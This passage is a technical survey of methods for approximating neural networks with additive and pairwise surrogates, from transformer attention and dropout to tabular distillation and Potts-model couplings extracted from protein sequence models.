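Most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. Attention computes a weight for each token, uses a softmax to make the weights add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of vectors that represent the tokens. The softmax makes each token's contribution depend on all the others.

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that, except in trivial cases, a transformer without positional information can't be an additive function of its tokens across texts of different lengths. Their proof uses a text that repeats one word. Attention averages identical vectors, which gives the same vector however many there are, so the output stays the same as the text grows. An additive model would have to add the word's weight each time. Positional information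 could make the output depend on length, but the later layers would then have to undo the softmax for every possible text.

One experiment used texts of about 15 words from a ten-word vocabulary, with labels whose log-odds were an exact sum of word weights. Transformers trained on these texts gave nearly constant outputs for texts that repeated the word "perfect", regardless of the text's length or the model's number of layers. Fully connected ReLU networks matched the sum much more closely.

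As an alternative surrogate, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token t a value v(t) and an importance s(t):

$$F=\frac{\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}\,v(t_i)}{\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}}$$

The numerator and the denominator are both sums, but the output is only their ratio, and a link function can't separate the two. Suppose word A has value 2, word B has value 0, and both have importance 0. The output is 2 for A, 1 for AB and 2/3 for ABB, so the first B lowers it by 1 and the second by only 1/3.

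The proof rules out exact equality over all lengths, but not a good fit. If all texts have the same length and all tokens the same importance, the denominator is constant and SLALOM is additive. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70 per cent less squared error than the next-best method. But on a test that deletes tokens in order of their scores, SLALOM did no better on average than SHAP, which gives each token a single score.

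### The number of terms and the effect of dropout

Even if the ceiling is high, the number of possible terms may be too large. It is C(N,k) for N inputs and order k:

| Inputs | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3.9 million |
| 784 | 784 | 306,936 | 80 million | 15.6 billion |

Each term can also be large. If every part has 20 possible values, a pair table has 400 entries and a table of order four has 160,000.

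A flexible network trained on limited data can pick up false patterns from any of these terms. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, argue that dropout, which randomly sets a fraction p of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step, works against this. All k inputs of an interaction are kept with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at p = 0.5 a main effect keeps half its strength on average and a product of four inputs keeps one sixteenth.

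The growth in the number of terms and the decay in their survival only partly cancel, although the paper describes them as effectively cancelling. With 25 inputs and p = 0.5, their product rises from 12.5 at order one to about 4,200 at order eight before it falls.

Lengerich and colleagues measured which orders a network had learned by distilling it into decision trees of limited depth. They first fitted a sum of depth-one trees to the network's outputs. Each of these trees splits on a single input, so their sum is an additive model. They then fitted trees of depth two to what was left over, followed by trees of depth three, and took the variance of each stage as the strength of that order.

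They checked the method on networks that had learned a product of one, two or three inputs, where all the variance should sit at one known order. With 100 samples, the shallow trees fitted poorly and the method exaggerated the high orders. The estimates improved with 1,000 samples and again with 10,000, and in no case did the method overstate the low orders. A small sample can therefore make a network look less additive than it is. (The checkerboard estimates of Bordt and von Luxburg erred in the other direction, so the sign of the error depends on the method.)

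Lengerich and colleagues then trained networks on pure noise, with 1,500 examples and 25 inputs, so that everything the networks learned was spurious. More dropout reduced the learned effects overall and moved the remaining variance towards low orders. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had a similar but modest effect, and strong weight decay made the networks learn constant functions.

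When the data contain real interactions, heavy dropout can hurt performance. The researchers added k new features to a set of newsgroup documents, along with a new class that was correct only if all k features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. The best rate for predicting demand for shared bicycles in New York was zero. Heavy dropout in training is thus a reason to expect a low-order function, but the order still has to be measured. Dropout on hidden units is weaker evidence, since it acts on interactions between those units, each of which may already combine many inputs.

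### Neural-ANOVA as an analytical route

Neural-ANOVA, the method that represents an integral by a specially trained network, can also show how the error falls as the order rises. With two inputs, the trained network N gives the integral of the target function over a rectangle with lower corner (l₁, l₂) and upper corner (u₁, u₂) as

$$N(u_1,u_2)-N(l_1,u_2)-N(u_1,l_2)+N(l_1,l_2)$$

With K inputs there are 2ᴷ corners, and training has to differentiate the network K times. Limmer and colleagues report that this works satisfactorily up to about ten inputs. Training on a seven-input piston simulation took 858 seconds, compared with 121 seconds for an ordinary network.

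The table gives their root mean squared errors on held-out data. The last two columns are for an unrestricted network and a separately trained additive network.

| Data | Order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | All orders | Ordinary network | Additive network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piston simulation | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.039 |
| Power plant output | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.057 |
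| Airfoil noise | 0.167 | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.044 | 0.123 |
| Concrete strength | 0.151 | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.071 |

The piston clearly requires interactions of order three and above, while the power plant requires almost none. On the concrete data, Neural-ANOVA's errors misleadingly suggest that pair terms matter a great deal. The additive network has a lower error than Neural-ANOVA with all orders allowed, so the apparent need for interactions came from poor fitting on a small dataset. The errors by order are therefore reliable only if Neural-ANOVA with all orders allowed matches the accuracy of an ordinary network, as it nearly does for the piston.

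The nonlinearity also matters. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the mixed derivatives that training relies on are zero almost everywhere. Limmer and colleagues found that ReLU versions lost much of their ability to fit.

### When an algorithm can find a compact form quickly

A network can fail every low-order test and still have a short explicit form, as one that computes parity does. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) studies when an algorithm can find such forms efficiently. The algorithm receives the network, including its weights, and random inputs from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a model from a simpler class that disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

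The easiest case is a single local function called a junta, a yes-or-no function that depends on only k of its d input bits. Computer scientists conjecture that learning a junta from noisy examples takes at least on the order of dᵏ steps. If a network already computes the junta, we can learn it by querying the network, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially in d and 2ᵏ. For ten relevant bits among 100, dᵏ is 10²⁰ and 2ᵏ is 1,024.

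Decision trees are harder. A tree is also a sum of local functions, with one AND for each path that ends in the answer 1, and a tree of depth r has no term of order above r. But finding the tree from queries alone is NP-hard, which means that nobody expects a fast algorithm for all cases. Boix-Adserà gets around this with an assumption about the network's internal representation. Let φ(x) be the list of the outputs of all internal units. For every path S that starts at the root of the tree, some set of coefficients w_S must satisfy

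$$w_S\cdot\varphi(x)=\mathrm{AND}_S(x)\quad\text{for all }x,\qquad \|w_S\|\le\tau$$

Each intermediate step of the tree exactly equals a weighted sum of the internal units, and the weights are not too large. This is a form of the linear representation hypothesis.

The algorithm starts from the empty path and tries adding each bit or its negation. It keeps the resulting AND only if a linear fit to the internal units reproduces it, then extends each AND it kept by another bit. A lemma limits how many ANDs of a given length any representation of bounded size can contain, which limits how many candidates the search has to extend. The algorithm then assembles the best tree from the ANDs it kept. On uniformly random bits, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of internal units, the size of the tree, the required accuracy and the bounds on the coefficients and activations.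 For arbitrary input distributions, it also grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

To test the assumption, Boix-Adserà trained networks on random trees over 100 bits and tried to recover the trees from the networks. At depth three, keeping 50 ANDs per round recovered all five trees. At depth five, keeping 10 gave trees that were correct on 69 to 81 per cent of inputs, while keeping 1,000 gave four perfect trees and one that was correct on 97 per cent. The run with 1,000 took about 540,000 linear fits, roughly 0.02 per cent of what an exhaustive search would need. The test used only artificial data, and all the functions the networks had learned were already small trees.

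How often other networks meet the assumption is unclear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. An approximation of unknown quality is not enough for the theorem, which requires every step of the tree to be present. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) keeps the assumption but applies it to simple steps of algorithms on graphs. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) instead proposes distilling a network into a model with a hypothesized structure and treating success as evidence that the network has that structure.

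Ignoring computing time, log(1/δ)/ε random inputs are enough if the simpler class can match every network in question to any desired accuracy, where ε is the error and δ is the chance of failure. For an error of 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of success, that is 461 inputs, however complicated the networks are. But usually no low-order sum matches the network exactly, and the goal is to find the closest one. Boix-Adserà proves that for some classes, this requires a number of inputs that grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for 100-bit inputs.

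## Fitting an additive model to a network on tabular data

The usual way to approximate a network with a low-order sum on tabular data is ordinary regression, with the network's outputs in place of the labels. The tables in this section have 8 to 81 columns, so one regression can include every main effect and often every pair term.

### Choosing the queries

The simplest inputs for querying the network are real rows. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) uses either the network's training rows without their labels or new unlabelled rows. Each row requires one query, and the fit minimises the error on the kind of input the network will receive in use. New rows are safer, since the network may have memorised parts of its training data.

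The alternative is to make up rows, for example by shuffling each column separately. This preserves each column's distribution but makes the columns independent. The supply of rows is practically unlimited, and because the columns are independent, the main effects stay the same whether or not the fit includes pair terms. But shuffling also produces rows that could never occur, such as freezing air that feels like 30 degrees. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the model was never trained on such combinations and will probably not be given them in use, so its outputs for them can be misleading.

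A compromise is to shuffle a column only among rows with similar values in the columns correlated with it. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), this avoids most impossible rows but makes the column look less important than it is. Real rows are better for fitting a surrogate that will stand in for the network, while shuffled rows help show how the network responds when one column changes and the others don't.

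### Fitting main effects, then pairs

The additive model's targets are the network's raw outputs for regression and its logits for classification. Logits are used because the conversion to probabilities is nonlinear, so a model that is additive in the logit would have interactions between features in the probability.

Each main effect is a curve over one column, which Tan and colleagues fit with either splines or shallow decision trees. Splines are smooth curves made of joined cubic pieces, with a penalty on wiggles. The tree method fits a small tree to the remaining error using one column, adds it to that column's curve, and moves to the next column, cycling through the columns many times. Because single trees vary a lot with the sample, the researchers average many of them. Trees follow sudden jumps better than splines, but their curves get jagged where there are few rows. In one test,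 the researchers trained a network on medical measurements that experts had sorted into bins, then fitted the surrogate on the raw measurements. The surrogate's curves showed steps at the experts' bin boundaries, even though the surrogate had never been given them. On real data, trees and splines fitted about equally well.

The next step is to look at the leftover error, the network's output minus the surrogate's. If it is large, there are two possible reasons, and the ceiling from the advance test helps to tell them apart. Suppose main effects could explain 95 per cent of the variance and the surrogate explains 80. The curves then need more rows or more flexibility. If the ceiling is itself 80 per cent, only interactions can help. (The ceiling and the fit must use the same reference distribution.)

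One example of such an interaction comes from a network that predicts bicycle rentals. On working days, demand peaks from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 5 to 7 in the evening, while at weekends it peaks between 10 and 4. Adding a separate value for working days to a single curve for the hour cannot describe this difference. Including pair terms reduced the surrogate's error against the actual rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, while the network's error was 0.38.

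With 12 columns there are only 66 pairs, but more columns or higher orders require selecting which interactions to include. The standard method, FAST, greedily keeps the pairs that most reduce the leftover error. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses interactions by querying TabPFN, a large transformer trained on synthetic tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. For each row, the method hides some of the columns, records how the prediction changes and lists the strongest interactions. The interactions that appear on the most lists become terms in an additive model.

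On 79 small datasets, this selection had an average rank of 3.5 among nine methods for regression, compared with 4.6 for FAST. For classification, its average rank was 3.1, compared with 3.8 for FAST. It can also find interactions among three columns, which FAST can't. These ranks measure how well the additive model predicts the true labels. Jia and colleagues did not measure how closely it reproduces TabPFN. Someone extracting a surrogate from a particular network would have to query that network and judge the selected terms by their fidelity to it.

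After fitting, the pair terms need purifying so that they contain no main effects. The last step is to compute R² on rows that were not used to train the network or fit the surrogate.

### Distillation against three other kinds of curve

Other methods also produce one curve per column, and adding up the curves gives an additive model of the network. Tan and colleagues compared distillation with three of them:

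- Partial dependence sets the column to a given value in every row and averages the network's outputs.
- The Shapley-based method computes the column's Shapley value for each row and averages these over all rows with the same value in that column.
- The gradient-based method does the same with the network's derivative multiplied by the column's value.

They began with a function F₁ whose terms they knew. It is a sum of eight curves, one for each input. The curve for x₁ is the straight line 3x₁, the one for x₂ is x₂³, and the one for x₄ is bell-shaped. Some of the others have sharp corners or waves.

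The inputs were independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and two further inputs had no effect. An additive model trained directly on 50,000 examples learned the function almost perfectly, with an error of 0.02. A network with two hidden layers of 512 units had an error of 0.14, and one with a single layer of 8 units had an error of 0.46. The additive surrogates of these networks had errors of 0.12 and 0.46 against the true function because they reproduced the networks' mistakes, as surrogates should.

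Tan and colleagues also used the curves to predict where the networks would make errors. The large network's error rose from 0.14 to 0.17 on inputs where its curves differed from the true ones. The small network's error fell from 0.48, its overall error in this earlier run, to 0.42 on inputs where its curves were right. Both changes were small but in the predicted direction.

The second function adds three interactions:

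$$F_2=F_1+x_1x_2+|x_3|^{2|x_4|}+\sec(x_3x_5x_6)$$

An additive surrogate differed from the network by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for F₁. The surrogate missed the product x₁x₂, and the plots did not show this. The product averages to zero for any fixed x₁ or x₂, so the curves of both inputs looked the same as before. The next interaction averages to 1/(2|x₄| + 1) for a fixed x₄, which appeared as an upward spike in the curve of x₄, but a reader could not tell from the curves alone that the spike came from an interaction.

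When the inputs are independent, partial dependence, averaged Shapley values and the least-squares fit all estimate the main effect of the functional ANOVA, so their curves differ only through estimation error. Tan and colleagues conclude that the methods treat the non-additive parts slightly differently and that all of these treatments are valid, which overstates the difference between these three methods in this case. The gradient-based method estimates something else. It returns 3x₂³ for the term x₂³, so it gets even a purely additive function wrong unless the function is linear.

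When columns depend on each other, the other methods also give different results. In the earlier example of AND with a third, unused bit, the least-squares fit gives the third bit a term, while partial dependence gives it a flat line because changing that bit never changes the output.

### How closely the curves reproduced real networks

Real data has no known terms to compare the curves with, so Tan and colleagues measure fidelity, reported as the root mean squared difference between each sum of curves and the larger network's output. The units differ between datasets, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

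| Method | Bicycle rentals | Loan risk | Magic (particle signals) | Pneumonia | Credit (FICO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Distilled, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

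Distillation had the lowest error on every dataset, as expected, because it is the only one of these methods that minimises this error. On loan risk, its error was less than half that of any other method. On the rental data, though, the distilled curves had an error of 0.92 against the network, more than twice the network's own error of 0.38 on the task. These curves are the best main effects for that network, but they still describe it poorly. The small network was easier to copy on every dataset except the credit data.

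Averaging weakens the Shapley-based method. For a single row, the Shapley values add up to the network's prediction, but the value for "temperature" also depends on the hour and the other columns. Averaging it over all rows with the same temperature discards this dependence. When the researchers used each row's own values, the error against the true rentals was 0.37, compared with 1.02 after averaging.

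The curves can also reveal possible problems, which then need to be checked on the network itself. On the credit data, experts expected 16 columns to push the prediction consistently up or down. The distilled curves matched this expectation for 15 columns, but the curve for months since the applicant's most recent account opened showed the opposite effect. To check this, the researchers varied the column in the network's own inputs, and the prediction rose for 70 per cent of applicants.

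To test whether people can read the curves, Tan and colleagues gave each of 50 people with some training in machine learning or a technical field one of several descriptions of the rental network. The main comparison was between five curves and a decision tree of depth four, both distilled from the network and using the same five columns. Participants had to rank the columns by importance, describe the effect of the hour, work out how a prediction would change and find an error in the data.

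| Task | Five curves | Tree of depth four |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked all five columns correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Mentioned commuting or rush hour | 42% | 0% |
| Worked out a change in the prediction | 33% | 25% |
| Found the data error | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 min | 17.5 min |

Of the 24 people in this comparison, about four in one group found the data error, compared with one in the other. When the data had only two columns, a small tree was better for arithmetic. Everyone who had the tree could work out the change in the prediction, compared with 14 per cent of those who had curves. Curves seem to help people see a pattern and trees seem to help them compute a number, but the groups are too small to say by how much.

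### A basis for correlated columns

The generalized functional ANOVA handles correlated columns by requiring each term to be uncorrelated with every function that uses only some of its variables. Until recently, methods had to impose this condition during an optimisation. Ferrere and colleagues instead construct functions that satisfy it automatically, so ordinary regression on these functions gives the terms.

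They start from Legendre polynomials φ₁, φ₂ and so on, a standard family of polynomials that each average to zero between −1 and 1. For a pair of columns, they multiply one polynomial in each column and divide by p₁₂, the joint density of the two columns. For any function g of x₁ alone,

$$E\!\left[\frac{\phi_a(x_1)\phi_b(x_2)}{p_{12}(x_1,x_2)}\,g(x_1)\right]=\int\!\phi_a(x_1)\,g(x_1)\,dx_1\int\!\phi_b(x_2)\,dx_2=0$$

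The expectation weights each point by the density, which cancels the division, and the last integral is zero. The pair term therefore can't contain a main effect of x₁ or, by the same argument, of x₂, no matter how the columns depend on each other. Ferrere and colleagues prove that any function with finite variance can be represented in exactly one way by functions of this kind, taken over all sets of columns and all polynomial degrees.

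In practice the list must be finite, so the method allows only terms of order one or two and polynomials with a maximum degree between 4 and 10. It maps every column to the range from −1 to 1, estimates the densities from the data and raises any estimate below a small threshold to avoid dividing by values near zero. It then selects the useful functions and fits their coefficients by least squares. On a laptop this took between 0.1 and 6 seconds per network.

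The networks in the table had three hidden layers. The task score is R² for numerical predictions and accuracy for classifications. The order and degree that the researchers chose for each network determine the number of candidate functions.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Task score | Highest order | Candidate functions | Reconstruction R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 17,379 | 8 | 0.85 | 2 | 1,856 | 0.91 |
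| California house prices | 20,640 | 8 | 0.81 | 1 | 80 | 0.88 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | 0.85 | 1 | 140 | 0.94 |
| Electrical grid stability | 10,000 | 12 | 0.98 | 2 | 1,104 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.73 | 2 | 740 | 0.99 |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | 0.91 | 1 | 810 | 0.89 |

Main effects alone explained 88 to 94 per cent of the variance on three datasets, and main effects plus pair terms explained 91 to 99 per cent on the other three. This is good evidence that ordinary networks on such tables are mostly low-order, but the numbers are probably somewhat too high because Ferrere and colleagues computed R² on the entire dataset, including the rows they used for the fit. The diabetes result needs the most caution because there were almost as many candidate functions as rows. The selection step removes many of them, but measuring how much of the 0.99 would remain requires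 held-out rows. For the superconductivity data, pair terms up to degree ten would have added about 324,000 candidates, 15 times the number of rows.

Ferrere and colleagues argue against trying to explain the last few per cent, since doing so would mostly add noise to the curves. That is reasonable for a plot, but a surrogate that replaces the network should account for them too, because they are also part of what the network computes.

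The paper presents the estimator as a proof of concept and does not analyze how its error depends on the number of rows or the accuracy of the estimated densities. The theory also assumes that every column is bounded and that the joint density stays above some positive number, so every combination of values must be possible.

### An earlier route through the weights

*The Partial Response Network* (Lisboa, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2019) also starts from a trained network, but turns the terms it selects back into a network. It takes the median of every column as the baseline and computes the Möbius terms of the logit. The main effect of age, for example, is the change in the logit when age moves from its median to its actual value and every other column stays at its median. The paper then uses the Lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to choose the main effects and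 pair terms that best predict the true labels.

The rebuilding works because the researchers shift every column so that its median is zero. A column at its median then adds nothing to the hidden units, so a copy of the original network that keeps only one input computes that input's main effect, up to a constant. A copy that keeps two inputs computes their joint effect, and subtracting the two corresponding single-input copies removes the main effects. Multiplying each copy's output weights by the Lasso coefficients and adding the copies reproduces the selected sum exactly. The researchers then train the new network further on the original data.

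They tested it on five small datasets. The score is AUROC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Original network | Partial Response Network |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| German credit | 81.1 | 81.3 |
| Ionosphere radar | 94.6 | 98.1 |
| Breast cancer, original | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Breast cancer, diagnostic | 99.3 | 99.3 |

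On the radar data, the additive model scores 3.5 points higher than the original network, so the two can't be computing the same function. Lisboa and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the model as a fully interpretable representation of the network. Both the selection of terms and the final training use the true labels, and the researchers don't report the model's fidelity to the network. The method is an efficient way to design an accurate additive model, starting from the original network. Comparing the rebuilt network with the original before the final training would better show how much of the original the selected terms describe.

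### When two columns move together

The rental data contain both the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, trained a new network on the changed data and distilled it. A bump appeared in the curves for both columns, although they had used only the temperature column to decide which rental numbers to double.

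The network may use both columns, since either one allows it to predict the change. Or it may use only one, and the surrogate may have split the effect between them. Finding out would require changing one temperature while holding the other fixed, which takes rows unlike any the network trained on.

Two bits that are always equal show how much can depend on such rows. Networks that compute AND and OR give the same output on every real row, and with real rows as queries, one additive surrogate fits both perfectly. Shuffling the columns makes half of the queries mixed, and the two networks disagree on all of these. The best additive fits are now

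$$\text{AND: }\;-\tfrac14+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2\qquad\qquad\text{OR: }\;\tfrac14+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$$

On a real row with both bits on, the networks output 1, but their surrogates predict 0.75 and 1.25. With both bits off, the networks output 0, and the surrogates predict −0.25 and 0.25. The surrogates differ by 0.5 on every real row, although the networks never differ there. This difference comes entirely from the networks' outputs on mixed rows, which training did not determine. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that measures of a column's importance can be highly misleading for the same reason when they rely on shuffling columns that depend on each other.

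Dividing by the density doesn't solve this. When two columns are nearly copies of each other, their joint density is close to zero for most combinations of values, so the condition that Ferrere and colleagues' basis relies on almost fails. Their test didn't include this case, because they kept only the feeling temperature and dropped the other temperature column.

It helps to fit the surrogate once to real rows and once to shuffled rows. If a column's curve differs a lot between the two fits, its shape depends on the choice of queries and shouldn't be read as the effect of that column alone. Columns that are near-copies of each other, such as two temperature columns, can also be treated as a single input part, with one joint term fitted and plotted only where there are real rows. The joint term can't show which temperature the network uses, but the real rows can't show that either.

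## Extracting site and pair terms from models of biological sequences

Proteins are chains of amino acids and genes are chains of DNA bases, so each position in the chain is a natural input part. Each position holds one of 20 amino acids or one of 4 bases, so a main effect is a short list of numbers and a pair term is a small table. Neither needs splines or polynomials. But even a protein of 77 amino acids has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and nearly all of them are unlike any natural protein. A surrogate can fit well on random sequences and poorly on natural ones, or the reverse.

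### The Potts energy

To study a family of related proteins, biologists line up the known sequences so that each row is one protein and each column holds corresponding positions. If a protein has nothing in a column, its row has a gap there, which counts as a 21st letter alongside the 20 amino acids. A generative model trained on this alignment assigns a probability p(s) to every possible sequence s. Ideally, sequences that work well as proteins get a high probability, and damaging mutations lower the probability.

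The *energy* of a sequence is −log p(s), so a mutation that raises the energy by 1 makes the sequence about 2.7 times less probable. Independent effects multiply in the probability but add up in the energy, which makes the energy the better quantity to decompose. In a Potts model, or pairwise model, it has the form

$$E(s)=-C-\underbrace{\sum_i h_i(s_i)}_{\text{site terms}}-\underbrace{\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}(s_i,s_j)}_{\text{pair terms}}$$

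Each hᵢ is a list of 21 numbers, one for each letter at position i. Each Jᵢⱼ is a 21-by-21 table for positions i and j, and its entries are called couplings. Because of the minus signs, a large positive coupling means that the two letters are favored together. A family with 77 positions has 77 lists and 2,926 tables, or about 1.3 million numbers in total. Without the pair tables, the model is site-only, which is the additive model for sequences.

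Researchers usually fit Potts models directly to alignments of protein sequences. Positions that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together, so strong couplings between positions help predict the protein's structure. A Potts model fitted to an alignment describes the protein family. Fitting the model's tables of site and pair terms to a network's energies instead produces a surrogate for the network.

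### Two ways to choose the sequences

Feinauer, Meynard-Piganeau and Lucibello (2022), in *Interpretable pairwise distillations for generative protein sequence models*, do this for any generative model whose sequence probabilities they can compute or estimate. They draw many sequences, compute each one's energy in the original model, and choose C, h and J to minimise the average squared difference between that energy and the pairwise model's.

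The simplest choice is to draw sequences uniformly, with each of the 21 letters equally likely at every position. The positions are then independent, so the best fit is the functional ANOVA up to order two, and simple averages give every number:

$$\begin{aligned}C&=-\mathbb E[E]\\ h_i(a)&=-\mathbb E[E\mid s_i=a]-C\\ J_{ij}(a,b)&=-\mathbb E[E\mid s_i=a,s_j=b]-h_i(a)-h_j(b)-C\end{aligned}$$

Here E is the original model's energy. Every row and column of the resulting tables sums to zero, which physicists call the zero-sum gauge.

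The alternative is to sample from the original model, which produces sequences similar to those in the family. The positions are then correlated, so the terms overlap and averages no longer separate them. The least-squares solution would require solving a system of equations for all 1.3 million numbers at once, with a matrix of about 1.7 trillion entries. Feinauer and colleagues use gradient descent instead. They draw 10 million sequences, start with every number at zero, and repeatedly adjust the numbers to reduce the error on batches of 10,000 sequences. Some letters never appear at some positions in these samples, so the researchers give each sequence in a batch a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a uniformly random one.

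The two choices can give very different surrogates. Suppose the energy is the product of three signs, s₁s₂s₃. On uniform sequences this is a pure order-three interaction, and pair terms explain none of its variance. Now suppose that the signs are independent, s₃ is +1 in 95 per cent of natural sequences, and s₁ and s₂ are still equally likely to be +1 or −1. The product then equals s₁s₂ in 95 per cent of cases, and the pair term 0.9s₁s₂ explains 81 per cent of the variance. Many positions in real protein families vary as little as s₃, so a pair term can often approximate a higher-order one on natural sequences.

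### What the surrogates reproduced in five protein families

Feinauer and colleagues tested the method on the families of five proteins: BRCA1, GAL4, SUMO1, UBE4B and YAP1. Each dataset included laboratory measurements of how well mutated versions of one protein work. They trained two kinds of models on 90 per cent of each alignment and kept the rest for testing.

ArDCA, an autoregressive model, predicts each amino acid from those before it. It adds up site and pair terms, exponentiates the total, and divides by a normalising factor so that the probabilities of the 21 letters sum to 1. That factor depends on all the preceding amino acids together, so the energy can contain high-order terms even though the model's parameters look like those of a Potts model. The other kind of model, the variational autoencoder, generates a sequence from a few hidden numbers. Its probabilities have no simple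 formula, so the researchers estimated each from 5,000 random draws of the hidden numbers.

Their error measure is the root mean squared difference in energy, divided by the range of energies in the test set. If the standard deviation of the energies is one sixth of that range, an error of 10 per cent corresponds to an R² of 0.64, and an error of 1 per cent to an R² of 0.996.

For ArDCA, pairwise surrogates had errors of 1 to 10 per cent when fitted to uniform sequences and about 1 per cent or less when fitted to the model's own sequences. Site-only surrogates were considerably worse. The autoencoders were harder to approximate, but pairwise surrogates fitted to the autoencoders' own sequences mostly had errors well below 10 per cent on test sequences, and often close to 1 per cent.

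The ArDCA surrogates did at least as well on the test sequences least like any training sequence as on the other test sequences. They did worst on the laboratory mutants, which are very close to the training set. On the BRCA1 family, ArDCA's energies varied most among sequences close to the training data, so the surrogate had more variation to reproduce there.

The researchers then ranked the mutants by energy and compared this ranking with the laboratory measurements. Pairwise surrogates fitted to ArDCA's own sequences almost matched ArDCA's performance, while those fitted to uniform sequences did worse. On SUMO1, the site-only surrogates predicted the measurements better than both ArDCA and the pairwise surrogates, even though they approximated ArDCA less closely than the pairwise surrogates did.

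### What this says about higher-order interactions

The improvement from changing the sampling distribution is evidence that ArDCA contains higher-order interactions. If its energy were exactly pairwise, fitting on either uniformly sampled sequences or the model's own sequences would recover it. The low error on natural sequences therefore shows that pair terms can approximate the higher-order terms on those sequences, but not that the higher-order terms are absent.

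Feinauer and Lucibello (2020), in *Reconstruction of Pairwise Interactions Using Energy-Based Models*, warn that a pairwise model fitted to data with strong higher-order interactions may describe even the pair interactions incorrectly. They tested this on artificial data with known random couplings between pairs of 64 two-valued positions, plus 64 three-way interactions. The recovered couplings became less accurate as the three-way interactions grew stronger. Adding a small network to the pairwise model recovered the couplings substantially better than using the pairwise model or a network alone, because the network could fit the three-way interactions.

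The BRCA1 results suggest that a model with higher-order interactions can outperform a pairwise model for other reasons. ArDCA predicted the measurements better than EVMutation, a Potts model fitted directly to the alignment, but so did both the pairwise and site-only surrogates extracted from ArDCA. Feinauer and colleagues conclude that ArDCA's advantage more likely came from the training settings than from its higher-order interactions.

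The interactions ArDCA learned don't help predict the SUMO1 measurements, but the reason may lie in the measurements themselves. They cover only close variants of one protein, whose neighbourhood may differ from the rest of the family, and the experiment may have its own biases. The autoencoders showed a similar pattern. Strong weight decay, which may suppress interactions, gave the best predictions on SUMO1, but on GAL4 it reduced the correlation with the measurements to well below 0.5, compared with more than 0.6 for EVMutation.

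The study covers five families of short proteins and two kinds of fairly small models. It doesn't rule out important higher-order interactions in other proteins or larger models, and the researchers mention one known case, long runs of gaps in alignments.

### Couplings from a protein language model

The extraction above depends on a fixed alignment, which protein language models don't have. ESM-2, for example, learned to fill in hidden amino acids in sequences from many families. Given a sequence, it outputs a logit for every amino acid at every position. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, extract pair tables from these logits using the categorical Jacobian. They change each position in turn to each of the 20 amino acids and record how all the logits change.

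For a Potts model, this recovers the couplings exactly. The logit for amino acid b at position j is

$$h_j(b)+\sum_{i\ne j}J_{ij}(s_i,b)$$

so changing position i from a to a′ changes it by Jᵢⱼ(a′, b) − Jᵢⱼ(a, b). Every other term cancels. Doing this for all a′ and b gives the whole table up to constants, which centring the rows and columns removes.

For a protein with 300 amino acids, the single-change method takes 6,000 runs of the network and yields 36 million numbers. Measuring the same interactions by changing two positions at a time and comparing energies would take about 16 million runs. The single-change method needs far fewer runs because each one shows the effect on all positions at once. When the researchers only slightly altered the numbers that encode an amino acid, instead of replacing the amino acid, ESM-2's output hardly changed and the predicted contacts were less accurate.

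Zhang and colleagues combined each table into one score for the pair of positions and took the highest-scoring pairs as predicted contacts in the folded protein. They considered only pairs more than 24 positions apart in the chain and made one prediction for every two amino acids in the protein. On 1,431 proteins, 80 per cent of the predictions were correct, compared with 67 per cent for a pairwise model fitted to alignments. A contact predictor trained on known structures and attached to ESM-2 reached 87 per cent. The tables from larger versions of ESM-2 also correlated more strongly with the couplings from alignments, but the correlation levelled off at about 150 million parameters.

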